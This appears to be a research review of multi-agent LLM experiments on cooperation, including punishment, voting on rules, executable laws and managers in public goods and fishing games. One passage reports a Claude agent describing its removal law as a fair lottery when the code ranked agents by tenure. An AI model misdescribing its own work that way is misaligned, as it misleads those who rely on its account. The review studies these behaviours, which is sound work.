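The game follows the one in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008). The same four players stay together for ten rounds, and each receives 20 tokens a round. Every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In the punishment version, each player then sees what the others contributed and can assign each of them up to ten punishment points. A point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and the target does not learn who assigned it. Teo ran 24 groups of four per configuration to match a sample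 of 96 people from St. Gallen in Switzerland.

The table shows mean contributions in the tenth round, for models tuned to follow instructions and given a neutral description of the game.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
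| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |

Contributions fell by 13 to 20 percent for the four middle model sizes. The group loses 0.6 tokens for each token withheld from the pot, so each agent running on the 3-billion-parameter model ended that round about 1.4 tokens poorer, not counting what it spent on punishing others or lost by being punished.

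Among people, much of the gain from punishment comes from preventing the decline in contributions that usually occurs without it. The agents' contributions did not decline without punishment, which explains part of the contrast with people. The agents could still have contributed more, since those using the largest model were keeping 12 of their 20 tokens in the last round.

### Whom the agents punished

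Punishment can only discipline free riders if it falls on them. Teo tested whether it did by calculating how the punishment an agent received changed with its contribution. A positive slope means agents who gave more were punished more. The last column is the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next.

| Model size | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round | Link between being punished and punishing |
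|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

At three sizes the agents mostly punished high contributors. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors.

People also punish high contributors, which Herrmann and colleagues called antisocial punishment. They ran their experiment with 16 groups of participants around the world. Some groups punished high contributors as much as low ones, while others punished only low contributors. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, a later review, reports substantial antisocial punishment among students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, but not among students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu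 and Zurich. It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law, and in some places it was strong enough to cancel the effect of punishment on cooperation. Punishment therefore produces a gain of twelve tokens only in some human groups, and Teo's agents would look less unusual compared with others.

Among people, antisocial punishment can be a form of revenge. Teo found almost no link between an agent being punished and punishing others in the next round, and concluded that the agents were reacting by reflex to whoever had contributed most conspicuously. The first-round slopes for the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models support this, because nobody had yet been punished. The 7-billion model does not fit this explanation, since its agents punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the game as a whole.

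The agents gave their punishment decisions as text, and the program that read them recorded a zero when it could not find a number. Teo therefore treats the recorded amounts as a lower bound, but thinks the slopes and correlations are not much affected. They may be affected more than Teo thinks. If the program had recorded zeros for a random half of the decisions, every slope would have been half its true size, and the correlations would have been smaller too. Some retaliation could also have gone unrecorded.

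### Four names for the same sanction

The word "punishment" might have deterred the agents, so Teo repeated the experiment at four model sizes with the same prices, calling what the agents could assign "deduction points", "fees", plain "points" or "punishment points". The figures are again mean contributions in the last round. Those for "deduction points" are identical to the figures in the main comparison, so the main comparison seems to have used that label.

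| Model size | No punishment stage | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

The harshest of the four labels produced the lowest contributions at one model size, 7 billion parameters, and the highest at the other three. Teo infers that the economic cost of the sanction, rather than its name, lowered cooperation.

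That inference seems too strong. The 14-billion model's contributions varied by almost 5 tokens between labels, more than twice the drop that Teo attributes to the punishment stage. Either wording matters in some way unrelated to how harsh it sounds, or the results vary this much by chance. Teo reports no margins of error for the contributions, so we cannot tell which. Contributions were lower with the stage than without it in 15 of the 16 combinations, but these comparisons are not independent because those in each row share a single baseline. The evidence that the stage produced nothing like the gain seen in people is much stronger than the evidence that it slightly lowered contributions.

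### What the agents knew about the punishment

The prompts in Teo's appendix suggest a simpler reason why punishment did not work. Teo says the appendix reproduces every prompt exactly. The prompts asking agents how much to contribute describe the endowment, the pot and the number of rounds, but do not mention punishment. If the agents in the punishment version received these prompts, they chose their contributions without knowing that anyone could punish them. At most, they could have noticed that they had earned less than expected in earlier rounds.

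Fehr and Gächter's students knew the rules before they started, so the threat of punishment could influence them before anyone was punished. Teo's agents apparently had no such threat to respond to. The experiment therefore tests whether unexplained losses make agents contribute more, and learning from those losses is much harder than responding to a known threat.

The prompt for the punishment decision is also very short. It lists what each player "put in the pot" and the price of a point, but does not mention that the pot benefits everyone. Without that information, a model might not recognise a high contribution as generous, which could account for some of the antisocial punishment. The prompt also omits whether anyone punished the agent in the previous round. Unless the agents had some other memory of this, they could not have retaliated, and the design would explain the near-zero correlation.

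The largest model did respond to other information about the rules. When the prompt described a game with an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, instead of a fixed length of ten rounds, its agents contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more. Announcing the punishment stage in the prompt might also have affected them.

### A donor game in which agents knew they could be punished

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, told their agents about punishment. They used a donor game, which pairs agents at random. One agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much of its resources to give up, and the other, the recipient, receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a donor cannot expect the recipient to give anything back. But donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, and what that recipient's own partner had given before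 that, up to three steps back, so an agent that gives generously can earn a reputation that leads others to give to it.

Twelve agents played for twelve rounds, starting with 10 units each. The richer half then survived into the next generation, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. This continued for ten generations. In a second version, donors could also spend some of their resources to remove twice as much from the recipient, and the prompt included a warning that others might punish them too.

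Punishment left Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents with more resources, made Gemini 1.5 Flash agents substantially poorer and hardly affected GPT-4o agents. Resources are counted after subtracting what agents spent on punishment, so they measure net welfare. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 percent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 percent and Claude agents in 0.06 percent.

Claude's agents punished about four times, or in 0.06 percent of 7,200 encounters (six pairs × twelve rounds × two games per generation × ten generations × five runs). If punishment helped these agents, it did so almost entirely as a threat.

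Chance could also explain much of the difference. Without punishment, cooperation developed in three of the five Claude runs. The first generation in those three runs had donated 50, 53 and 54 percent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails when initial generosity is below some threshold. The improvement they saw with punishment could therefore have come from a few first generations that happened to be more generous. Their results are also mainly of historical interest now, since newer models have replaced all three models they tested.

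### A restaurant bill with assigned strategies

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for punishment. It uses the diner's dilemma, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill and each member is tempted to order the expensive meal. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B played ten rounds in two groups of four. After each round, they could punish those who had ordered the expensive meal.

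The prompts assigned each agent one of four strategies, taken from a mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

- Easy-going cooperators order the cheap meal and never punish.
- Cooperator-punishers order the cheap meal and punish those who do not.
- Moralists also punish anyone who fails to punish, which addresses second-order free riding.
- Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, and cooperate from then on.

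After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen other agent and might copy its strategy. For an agent with payoff $\pi_A$ and a role model with payoff $\pi_B$, the probability of copying was

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_B - \pi_A)}}$$

An agent copies its role model 95 percent of the time if it is 3 points behind and half the time if their payoffs are equal.

The researchers ran each of two starting mixtures of strategies once under each of three penalty rules. When the prompt left the penalty to the model, reluctant cooperators took over in both mixtures. When punishing took 1 from the punisher and 3 or 6 from the target, reluctant cooperators declined or disappeared, and moralists and cooperator-punishers replaced them. These two strategies earn the same once nobody is left to punish, so chance decides which of them spreads.

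These runs provide little evidence on whether punishment changes an LLM agent's inclinations, because the prompt told reluctant cooperators to cooperate after being punished, and the agents followed their assigned strategies in every ordering decision. A formula then determined which strategies spread. The simulation mainly confirms that a language model can act out Boyd and Richerson's strategies, and that in this setting they spread roughly as the mathematics predicts.

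The study also had no version without punishment. Punishment failed in the runs with unspecified penalties, which come closest to showing what the model does on its own. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that the model chose penalties too small to make the expensive meal unprofitable.

### Punishment combined with talk

Talk was the best predictor of success in Alsobay and colleagues' experiments on punishment among people. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of talk in groups of four LLM agents, each running on a different model. They began with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if everyone else does. Letting each agent send one word beforehand raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent.

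Cooperation is harder to sustain in a public goods game because a player earns more by free riding even when everyone else cooperates. Madmoun and Lahlou added communication to a ten-round version with a punishment stage, using two multipliers.

| Multiplier | Talk | Share contributed | Mean total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
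| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At the usual multiplier of 1.6, talk increased contributions but reduced earnings by 31 percent. The extra contributions alone should have raised earnings by about 11 percent, so the groups must have lost far more to punishment than they gained from cooperating. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the loss to exploitation and punishment of agents who signalled cooperative intentions. Exploitation only moves tokens between members, so it cannot account for a loss to the whole group.

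With a multiplier of 4 and four players, each token contributed returns 1 token to the contributor, so players lose nothing by contributing and this version is no longer a social dilemma. Earnings still rose by only 5 percent, although the increase in contributions from 55 to 100 percent should have raised them by about half. Madmoun and Lahlou describe the result as optimal welfare, but if the endowment and number of rounds were the same in both versions, a large share of the possible earnings is missing.

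Both sides of each comparison included punishment, so the experiment shows only the effect of adding talk to punishment. In 1992, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner separated the effects of talk and punishment in an experiment with people. They found that participants sharing a common-pool resource gained little from fining one another when they could not talk, because the fines used up the benefit. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines did much better. Dante (2025) rebuilt this experiment with LLM agents in *Behavior in Silico* and reports that they reproduced its central results. If so, agents can benefit from combining talk with sanctions, at least in that setting. However, the original experiment is famous, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of it.

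### Why the results disagree

The most important difference between Teo's game and the donor game is probably whether agents knew about the punishment when they decided how much to give. Claude's agents in the donor game knew about it and almost never had to punish, whereas Teo's agents apparently did not know, so the threat could not deter them.

Agents also need to recognise what deserves punishment. Teo's agents saw only a list of numbers, and most of the models were small. The largest model did tend to punish low contributors, so a more capable model might need less explanation.

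In the donor game and the diner's dilemma, more successful strategies replaced less successful ones. Punishment could therefore also spread cooperation by lowering free riders' payoffs, even if no agent learned from it. Teo's groups kept the same four agents throughout, so any improvement had to come from agents changing their own behaviour.

Vallinder and Hughes gave three models the same game and the same prompts and got three different results, so differences in design can't fully explain why results vary. Wording can also matter a great deal, even when it doesn't change the rules. In another part of their study, Madmoun and Lahlou gave agents lessons from earlier games before having them play the public goods game with punishment. Agents who received strategic lessons written by another model earned 153.6 tokens, while those who received bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully"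 earned 251.1. That gap is larger than the one that talk produced at the same multiplier.

An easy improvement to Teo's experiment would be to add one sentence about the punishment stage to the contribution prompt, to test whether the threat of punishment raises contributions. A second version with the same sentence but no actual punishment would show how much of any gain came from the words alone.

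## Groups that vote on their own limits and penalties

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the rules on punishment and the agents only decided whether to use them. A group can also vote on its own rules, such as how much each member may take and what happens to anyone who takes more. A vote alone does not stop anyone from exceeding the limit, so either the members must follow the rule and deal with those who break it, or the program running the simulation must enforce it.

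### What people vote for

Economists call punishment by fellow members an informal sanction. A formal sanction is imposed by an official body under a rule that fixes in advance who pays what. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *State or Nature?*, work out when a formal scheme is worth having. If each token in the pot returns $m$ tokens to every member, a player who keeps a token gains $1 - m$, so a fine of $s$ per token kept deters free riding if $s > 1 - m$. The scheme may cost each member $F$ tokens a round to run. With $n$ members and an endowment of $E$ each, the group still gains if $F < (mn - 1)E$. For four players with 20 tokens each and $m = 0.4$, any fine above 0.6 per token deters free riding, and the group gains if the scheme costs each member less than 12 tokens a round.

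Selfish and rational players should therefore vote for any formal scheme that costs less than this. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, found that people chose informal sanctions surprisingly often and used them successfully, although their votes also depended on the cost of the formal scheme. Kamei and colleagues also let people set the terms of the formal scheme, including fines too small to deter anyone and fines on high contributors. With practice, participants aimed the fines at free riders and made them large enough to deter. Formal schemes that were free to set up were popular and worked well. When the scheme had a fixed cost, informal sanctions were more popular and more efficient.

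Voting can also make a rule work better. Markussen and colleagues found that informal sanctions, and formal ones too weak to deter, were more efficient when a group had voted for them. A possible reason, which Kamei and colleagues suggest for informal sanctions, is that the vote shows members that most others are willing to punish free riding. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) showed that players can have good reason to form a sanctioning institution even if it binds only some of them. People in the experiment did form such institutions, which raised cooperation and welfare, but groups did not always succeed.

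### A fishing policy that nobody has to follow

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), ten agents fished from a shared lake and voted every round on a community policy. Unlike in GovSim, the agents were not told how the stock regrows. Each needed a fixed amount of fish per round and died if its savings fell below zero.

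A round has four steps. The researchers first wrote them as formulas for simple rule-based agents and then adapted them for LLM agents.

1. **Harvest.** Agent $i$ chooses an effort $e_i$ between 0 and 1. With a stock of $R$ and a fishing efficiency of $\alpha$, it catches $h_i = \alpha e_i R$. The fish left over, $R^+$, then regrow to

$$R^+ + r R^+\left(1 - \frac{R^+}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the most the lake can hold and $r$ is the growth rate.

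2. **Punishment.** A rule-based agent sometimes inspects a random neighbour and may punish it for exceeding the group's limit. An LLM agent sees a summary of what some of the others did and names one to punish, or nobody. An agent's savings $P_i$ change to

$$P_i + h_i - c - \gamma B_i - \beta V_i$$

where $c$ is what it eats, $B_i$ is 1 if it punished someone and $V_i$ is 1 if someone punished it.

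3. **Imitation.** A rule-based agent compares its average payoff with that of a random other agent and may copy that agent's strategy. The probability follows the same formula as in the diner's dilemma, with the payoff difference multiplied by a constant $\delta$. A larger $\delta$ makes the agent more likely to copy whoever is ahead. LLM agents do not copy anything directly. They read how others fared and draw their own conclusions.

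4. **Vote.** Each rule-based agent proposes a maximum catch, and the median proposal becomes the limit. If five agents propose 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14 fish, the limit is 5, and the greediest agent gains nothing by asking for 100 instead of 14. LLM agents each propose a policy in a sentence and then vote on the proposals. The winning sentence goes into everyone's prompt in the next round.

The lake held up to $K = 300$ fish. Fish regrow fastest when fishing leaves the lake half full, adding $rK/4$ fish a round. That is 45 fish (4.5 per agent) in the rich setting ($r = 0.6$) and 15 fish (1.5 per agent) in the harsh one ($r = 0.2$).

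To see what sustained the groups, the researchers removed the vote, the information about other agents' payoffs, or both. They did this with three models and counted the rounds before the stock collapsed or the first agent died, up to 50.

| | No vote | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| No learning from others' payoffs | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Learning from others' payoffs | 17.6 | about 23 |

Gupta and colleagues do not give the figure for the complete version, at the bottom right. It follows from their overall average of 20.98, which seems to weight all four versions equally, judging by the number of runs in their statistical tests. The vote helped in both rows. Learning from successful neighbours hardly helped without a vote and seems to have made things worse with one, perhaps because agents copied neighbours who got rich from overfishing.

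These averages combine very different results. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups running on the other two models lasted 32.3. Among these vote-only groups, those that began with selfish personal strategies, such as taking as much as possible before others do, lasted 38.2 rounds, compared with about 21.5 for the rest. A selfish start could be an advantage because any death ended the run, and altruistic groups sometimes fished so little that a member starved.

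It is hard to tell whether the policy worked through goodwill or fear of punishment, because the LLM agents could punish one another in all four versions. The researchers switched punishment off only for the rule-based agents, whose cooperation then collapsed faster. Punishment was also unusually easy. According to the list of parameters, the punisher lost nothing ($\gamma = 0$), so second-order free riding could not arise. The penalty $\beta$ was 10 fish, which exceeded two rounds of sustainable catch even in the rich setting, so a single penalty could kill an agent and end the run.

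Agents proposed some policies that the simulation could not carry out. In one DeepSeek-R1 group, the agents had agreed by round 10 to reduce their effort to 0.6, which each of them could do. By round 40 they were proposing that villagers pay a share of their earnings into a common pool, although the simulation had no pool and no way to give fish to anyone. By round 50 they were proposing that the pool support villagers 0 and 5.

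### Constitutions written by vote and by search

The same problem was much more widespread in *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), which compared rules that agents voted for with rules that an automated search found. Groups of six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game for forty rounds, with 10 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.5. An agent could spend up to 3 tokens on punishing another, who lost 3 tokens for each one spent. Every ten rounds an overseer removed the poorest player, leaving two at the end. Other groups gathered resources on a grid or traded goods.

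The deliberating groups started without rules. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose two amendments, and the group decided by majority vote. The researchers had switched off the debate stage, so the agents could not discuss the proposals before voting. The search also started without rules. Over thirty iterations, a language model wrote new versions of the rules, the simulation scored them, and the search built on the best ones. New groups then played under the final rules, which they could not change.

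The stability score combines three quantities between 0 and 1:

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

In the public goods game, $P$ is the agents' average wealth as a share of what full cooperation would bring, and $V$ is the share of agents still in the game at the end. The main text defines $C$ as free riding within a team, but the appendix defines it as the share of tokens that agents spent on punishment. Because of the overseer, $V$ was one third in every run of this game, so the score depends almost entirely on wealth.

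| Game | No constitution | Voted rules | Rules from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering on a grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search did clearly better than voting on the grid and in the standard public goods game. For the last two rows, the researchers lowered the multiplier but kept the rules from the search. At a multiplier of 0.75, contributing destroys value, but the rules still called for agents to contribute everything. Groups that could vote were able to adopt more suitable rules, and did better.

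The highest-scoring deliberating group in the standard game required everyone to contribute between 1 and 10 percent of their wealth. Contributions outside this range would be "automatically adjusted", with shortfalls deducted and any excess returned. Another of its rules called for taking 5 percent of communal wealth and giving it to the poorest players when inequality was high. The simulation made none of these adjustments, because a constitution was only text in the agents' prompts. Across all three games, 29 of the 30 deliberating groups adopted some kind of administrative penalty, and none adopted a rule telling members to punish one another at their own expense.

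The search found three short rules for the public goods game: contribute 10 tokens, announce that you will do so, and spend 1 token to punish someone who gave less. These rules were also only text, but an agent could carry out each one with an action the game already had. In a group of six, an agent that withholds all 10 tokens gains 7.5. Each punisher takes away 3, so the threat deters withholding if at least three of the other five agents follow the punishment rule.

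The 29 groups that voted for penalties do not fit well with Niranjani and colleagues' conclusion that self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members. The agents seem to have been willing to penalise one another as long as someone else enforced the penalties. They may also have misunderstood what a rule could do, because the prompt asking for amendments left out the available actions and the fact that the program would not carry out the rules. The prompt for the search included an explanation of free riding, the punishment action and the scoring formula, and the search also got feedback on how agents behaved under the rules it tested. Comparing the groups with the search therefore doesn't show how much depends on who writes the rules.

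The scores also suggest that punishment played a different role from the one Niranjani and colleagues describe. At a multiplier of 1, contributions neither create nor destroy tokens, so under the rules only punishment can make a group poorer. At that multiplier, $P$ averaged 0.750 under the rules from the search, 0.731 under voted rules and 0.654 without a constitution. The groups without a constitution must have lost about 13 percent of their wealth to punishment, although $C$ is zero for every run in the published tables. Voting on rules apparently helped groups by making agents punish one another less, even though the voted rules contained no sanction that worked.

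Groups playing under the rule to punish free riders, by contrast, seem to have punished almost nobody. Their average $P$ in the standard game was 0.744, and the maximum under full contribution is 0.75 because players whom the overseer removes stop earning. It is unclear whether the threat of punishment kept everyone contributing or the instruction to contribute 10 tokens was enough by itself, because nobody tested the list without its punishment rule.

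The score also does not show how badly this list failed at the lowest multiplier. An agent in a fully contributing group earned 15 tokens a round at a multiplier of 1.5 but only 7.5 at 0.75, when it could have had 10 by keeping everything. The score stayed at about 0.47 because $P$ measures wealth relative to full cooperation, and the payoff from full cooperation had also halved.

### Returning a greedy outsider's catch

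A voted penalty is more dependable if the program running the experiment carries it out. In the fishing experiment in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, one greedy outsider joined a group of otherwise cooperative agents, and the fish were gone within two to three rounds. Social pressure did not prevent this. The researchers then let a majority vote impose restitution, which the program carried out by immediately returning the outsider's catch to the lake. Outcomes improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs each. Ejecting the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well.

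GovSim's lake shows why timing matters. If the lake holds 100 tons of fish, and four agents take 10 tons each while an outsider takes 50, only 10 tons remain, which double to 20.

| Response | Stock next month |
|---|---|
| None | 20 tons, with the outsider still fishing |
| Eject the outsider | 20 tons |
| Return the catch after the fish have regrown | 70 tons |
| Return the catch before the fish regrow | 100 tons |

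After an ejection, the four remaining agents would have to stop fishing for three months to let the lake refill with fish. If the outsider had taken every fish, the lake could not refill at all. Returning the catch before the fish population regrows undoes the whole loss.

Restitution works even if the outsider does not care about penalties, because the returned fish are back in the lake whatever the outsider does next. A fine protects the lake only if the threat of it changes how someone fishes. Restitution also avoids the waste of tokens lost to punishment. The success of conversation depends much more on which models take part. Agents running on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it, but those running on the other models did not.

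This protection works only if most voters are honest. Three greedy agents in a group of five could use the same vote to confiscate the catch of the two who fish responsibly.

### Laws that run as code

Gregory Rehm gave agents much wider powers in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Five agents shared GovSim's lake for up to twelve rounds, and each needed 7 fish a round to survive. After fishing and talking, each agent could propose a law written as a short Python program. If a majority approved the law, the simulation ran it in every later round until the agents repealed or amended it.

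The laws could cap each agent's catch and set the share of any excess that the agent had to give up. They could also move fish between agents' savings accounts and a common treasury, or remove agents from the game. They could not create fish, overdraw the treasury or set a catch limit so low that the agent would starve. Before each vote, the program tried the law on a copy of the current situation, and its author could correct errors twice. Voters then saw a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately.

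Rehm used three lakes. The abundant one could regrow 50 fish a round, more than the 35 that five agents need. In the second, capacity fell until the lake could regrow only 32.5 fish a round, so a group had to save early surpluses. In the third, regrowth fell further, to 28, enough for only four agents. Eight models played five runs under each set of conditions.

| Lake and rules | Runs that lasted twelve rounds with no starvation | Mean number of agents left |
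|---|---|---|
| Abundant, no laws | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Abundant, laws | 75.0% | 3.98 |
| Tight, no laws | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Tight, laws | 5.0% | 0.62 |
| Too small, no laws | 0.0% | 0.45 |
| Too small, laws | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Too small, laws, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Too small, one agent decides | 15.0% | 0.47 |
| Too small, laws, 100 fish in the treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |

In the abundant lake, groups succeeded in 30 of 40 runs when they could make laws, compared with 21 of 40 when they could not. This difference could be due to chance, since its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. Much of the gain came from groups running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no successes to four out of five. Groups running on Mistral Small 4 did worse when they could make laws, going from three successes to one.

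Even if the gain is real, we cannot tell how much of it came from the program enforcing the laws. The groups without laws could talk, but they could not make formal proposals, see the results of a trial run or vote. A fairer test of enforcement would include groups that make laws through the same procedure but whose laws the program does not enforce.

The measure of success excludes runs in which anyone starved, but an agent voted out by the others does not count as having starved. A group that votes out four of its five members therefore counts as a success if the last one survives. The only successful group with ordinary laws in the smallest lake had done this.

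### Voting on who has to leave

When the lake could not support all the agents, they often proposed removing someone but rarely approved these proposals. Rehm classified 2,171 proposals from the ordinary law-making runs in all three lakes.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
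| Removal that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm concludes that the vote, not a lack of ideas, stopped groups from saving themselves. But many of the rejected laws were drastic. In the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 laws that named victims would have removed at least two agents, although a full lake could feed four of the five. An already depleted lake would have fed fewer, so some of these laws may have been necessary, but voters had good reason to hesitate. Self-interest also affected the votes. In the smallest lake, without extended reasoning, agents voted for removal laws they had written 66 percent of the time when the trial run named others as the victims, and 19 percent when it named the agents themselves.

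A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote the only law that passed and removed several agents at once. The law removed four members, including the agent that wrote it, and three of the four voted for it. The agent had described the selection in the code as a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had started together, so the ranking probably followed the order of the list.

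Rehm then took a law from one of the runs and put versions of it to a vote. Approval was 8.3 percent when the ballot named an agent that the law would remove at once, and 54.7 percent when the law would remove someone only if the stock fell to 10 fish. A follow-up varied the timing of the removal and the naming of the agent separately.

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
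| Removal only if the stock falls to 10 | 55.0% | 33.0% |

The two rows show votes on different policies, though Rehm describes them as votes on the same removal. A law that removes a member only when the lake is almost empty is milder, and may never remove anyone. Comparing the columns is fairer because the law is the same within each row. Naming the victim of a later removal lowered approval from 54 to 15 percent when the victim was the voter, but only from 56 to 51 percent when it was someone else. Most voters understood the law without the name, since two thirds of those who saw its summary mentioned the removal in their reasons.

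A short note in the prompt could change these votes even more. In another test, with a lake too small to support everyone, agents accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91 percent, and a note telling agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5 percent. The first note also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so the increase shows how strongly wording can influence agents, not how altruistic they are. Approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when removal required a documented violation and a prior warning, but by only 10 when agents were told that the removed agent would not survive.

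### Three ways around the deadlock

Extended reasoning made agents much more willing to pass laws of every kind. In the smallest lake, the approval rate rose from 24 to 62 percent, and groups passed about 11 laws per run instead of 4. All eleven successful runs involved removing members, so on average fewer than one agent was left across the 40 runs. Li and Shirado found that reasoning made agents contribute less in a one-off game, but here it helped more groups agree on rules, including harsh ones.

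Letting one agent enact laws without a vote worked less well. All six successes came from two models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single rulers enacted slightly fewer laws than the voting groups, and far fewer than the groups with extended reasoning, so the weaker result may be due to their having fewer laws as much as to the concentration of power.

Once the lake had shrunk, five agents needed 7 more fish a round than it could regrow, or at most 84 over the twelve rounds, so a full treasury of 100 fish was enough to keep everyone alive. Ten groups kept all five members, and proposals to remove anyone became rare. But the program paid nothing out until the agents passed a law telling it to, and 29 of the 40 groups failed. GPT-5.4 Nano's agents never produced a valid law. A Mistral Small 4 group passed one to help poor members, but its code credited their accounts without taking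 the fish from the treasury. The program cancelled every payment because the payments would have created fish from nothing. The trial run had not revealed the mistake because no one was poor enough then to qualify.

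## A manager who can punish and reward

Groups that vote on their own rules sometimes fail to agree, and sometimes adopt a penalty that nobody can carry out. Giving one member a budget for penalties and rewards avoids both problems. It also settles who spends resources on punishing free riders, which everyone would rather leave to someone else. However, this member may use the power badly or not at all.

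Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave LLM agents such a manager in a public goods game they call the Hierarchical Game. In their headline result, agents using xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in only 16 percent of their decisions on their own, but in every decision under a manager. However, the managed agents could also talk to one another, and this accounts for almost all of the increase.

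### What the manager can do

Five agents play twenty rounds with the usual 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. The manager contributes like the others and then sees what each of them gave, while the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from a worker or gives a worker 3.

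A fixed manager keeps the job for the whole game, and a rotating manager passes it on after one round. An elected manager faces a vote every five rounds. Before the vote, the manager defends its record, and the candidates make speeches and may send voters private offers. Whoever gets the most votes wins. The prompt tells all agents to maximise their own total earnings. It also tells workers that the manager can punish or reward them, which Teo's agents were apparently never told.

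The budgets are only just large enough to deter free riding. As with peer punishment at these prices, deterring one free rider takes five tokens, which impose a loss of 15, so the punishment budget covers two. If the manager spreads it over four free riders, each loses only 7.5. If the manager also promises 7.5 to every worker who contributes, the reward and punishment together make a difference of 15 between contributing and withholding, which is enough. But if all four workers then contribute, the rewards cost the manager 10 of the 32 tokens it earns that round. That leaves it with 22, hardly more than the 20 it would have had in a group where nobody contributed.

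### From 16 to 100 percent

The 16 percent comes from groups of five Grok agents with no manager and no way to communicate, and the 100 percent from groups that had a manager and could send public and private messages. Seyedin and colleagues also ran groups that could talk but had no manager, so we can separate the effect of a manager from the effect of communication. The table gives the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything, in groups where all five agents ran on the same model.

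| Model | No talk, first set of runs | No talk, second set | Talk, no manager | Talk and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96–100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 96–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 55.5% | 93% | 96–100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 97% | 100% | 96–100% |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 4.5% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Grok agents reached 95 percent cooperation through talk alone, so a manager could add at most 5 points. Qwen agents reached 62 percent through talk alone. With a manager, their cooperation ranged from 56 percent when the manager rotated to 76 percent when the manager was fixed. For the first four models, the last column gives the range under an elected manager in a related experiment, where the prompt also described the other players as humans, AI systems or a mixture. Qwen agents in that experiment cooperated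 in up to 96.5 percent of decisions. Depending on the runs compared, a manager lowered Qwen's cooperation by 6 points or raised it by more than 30.

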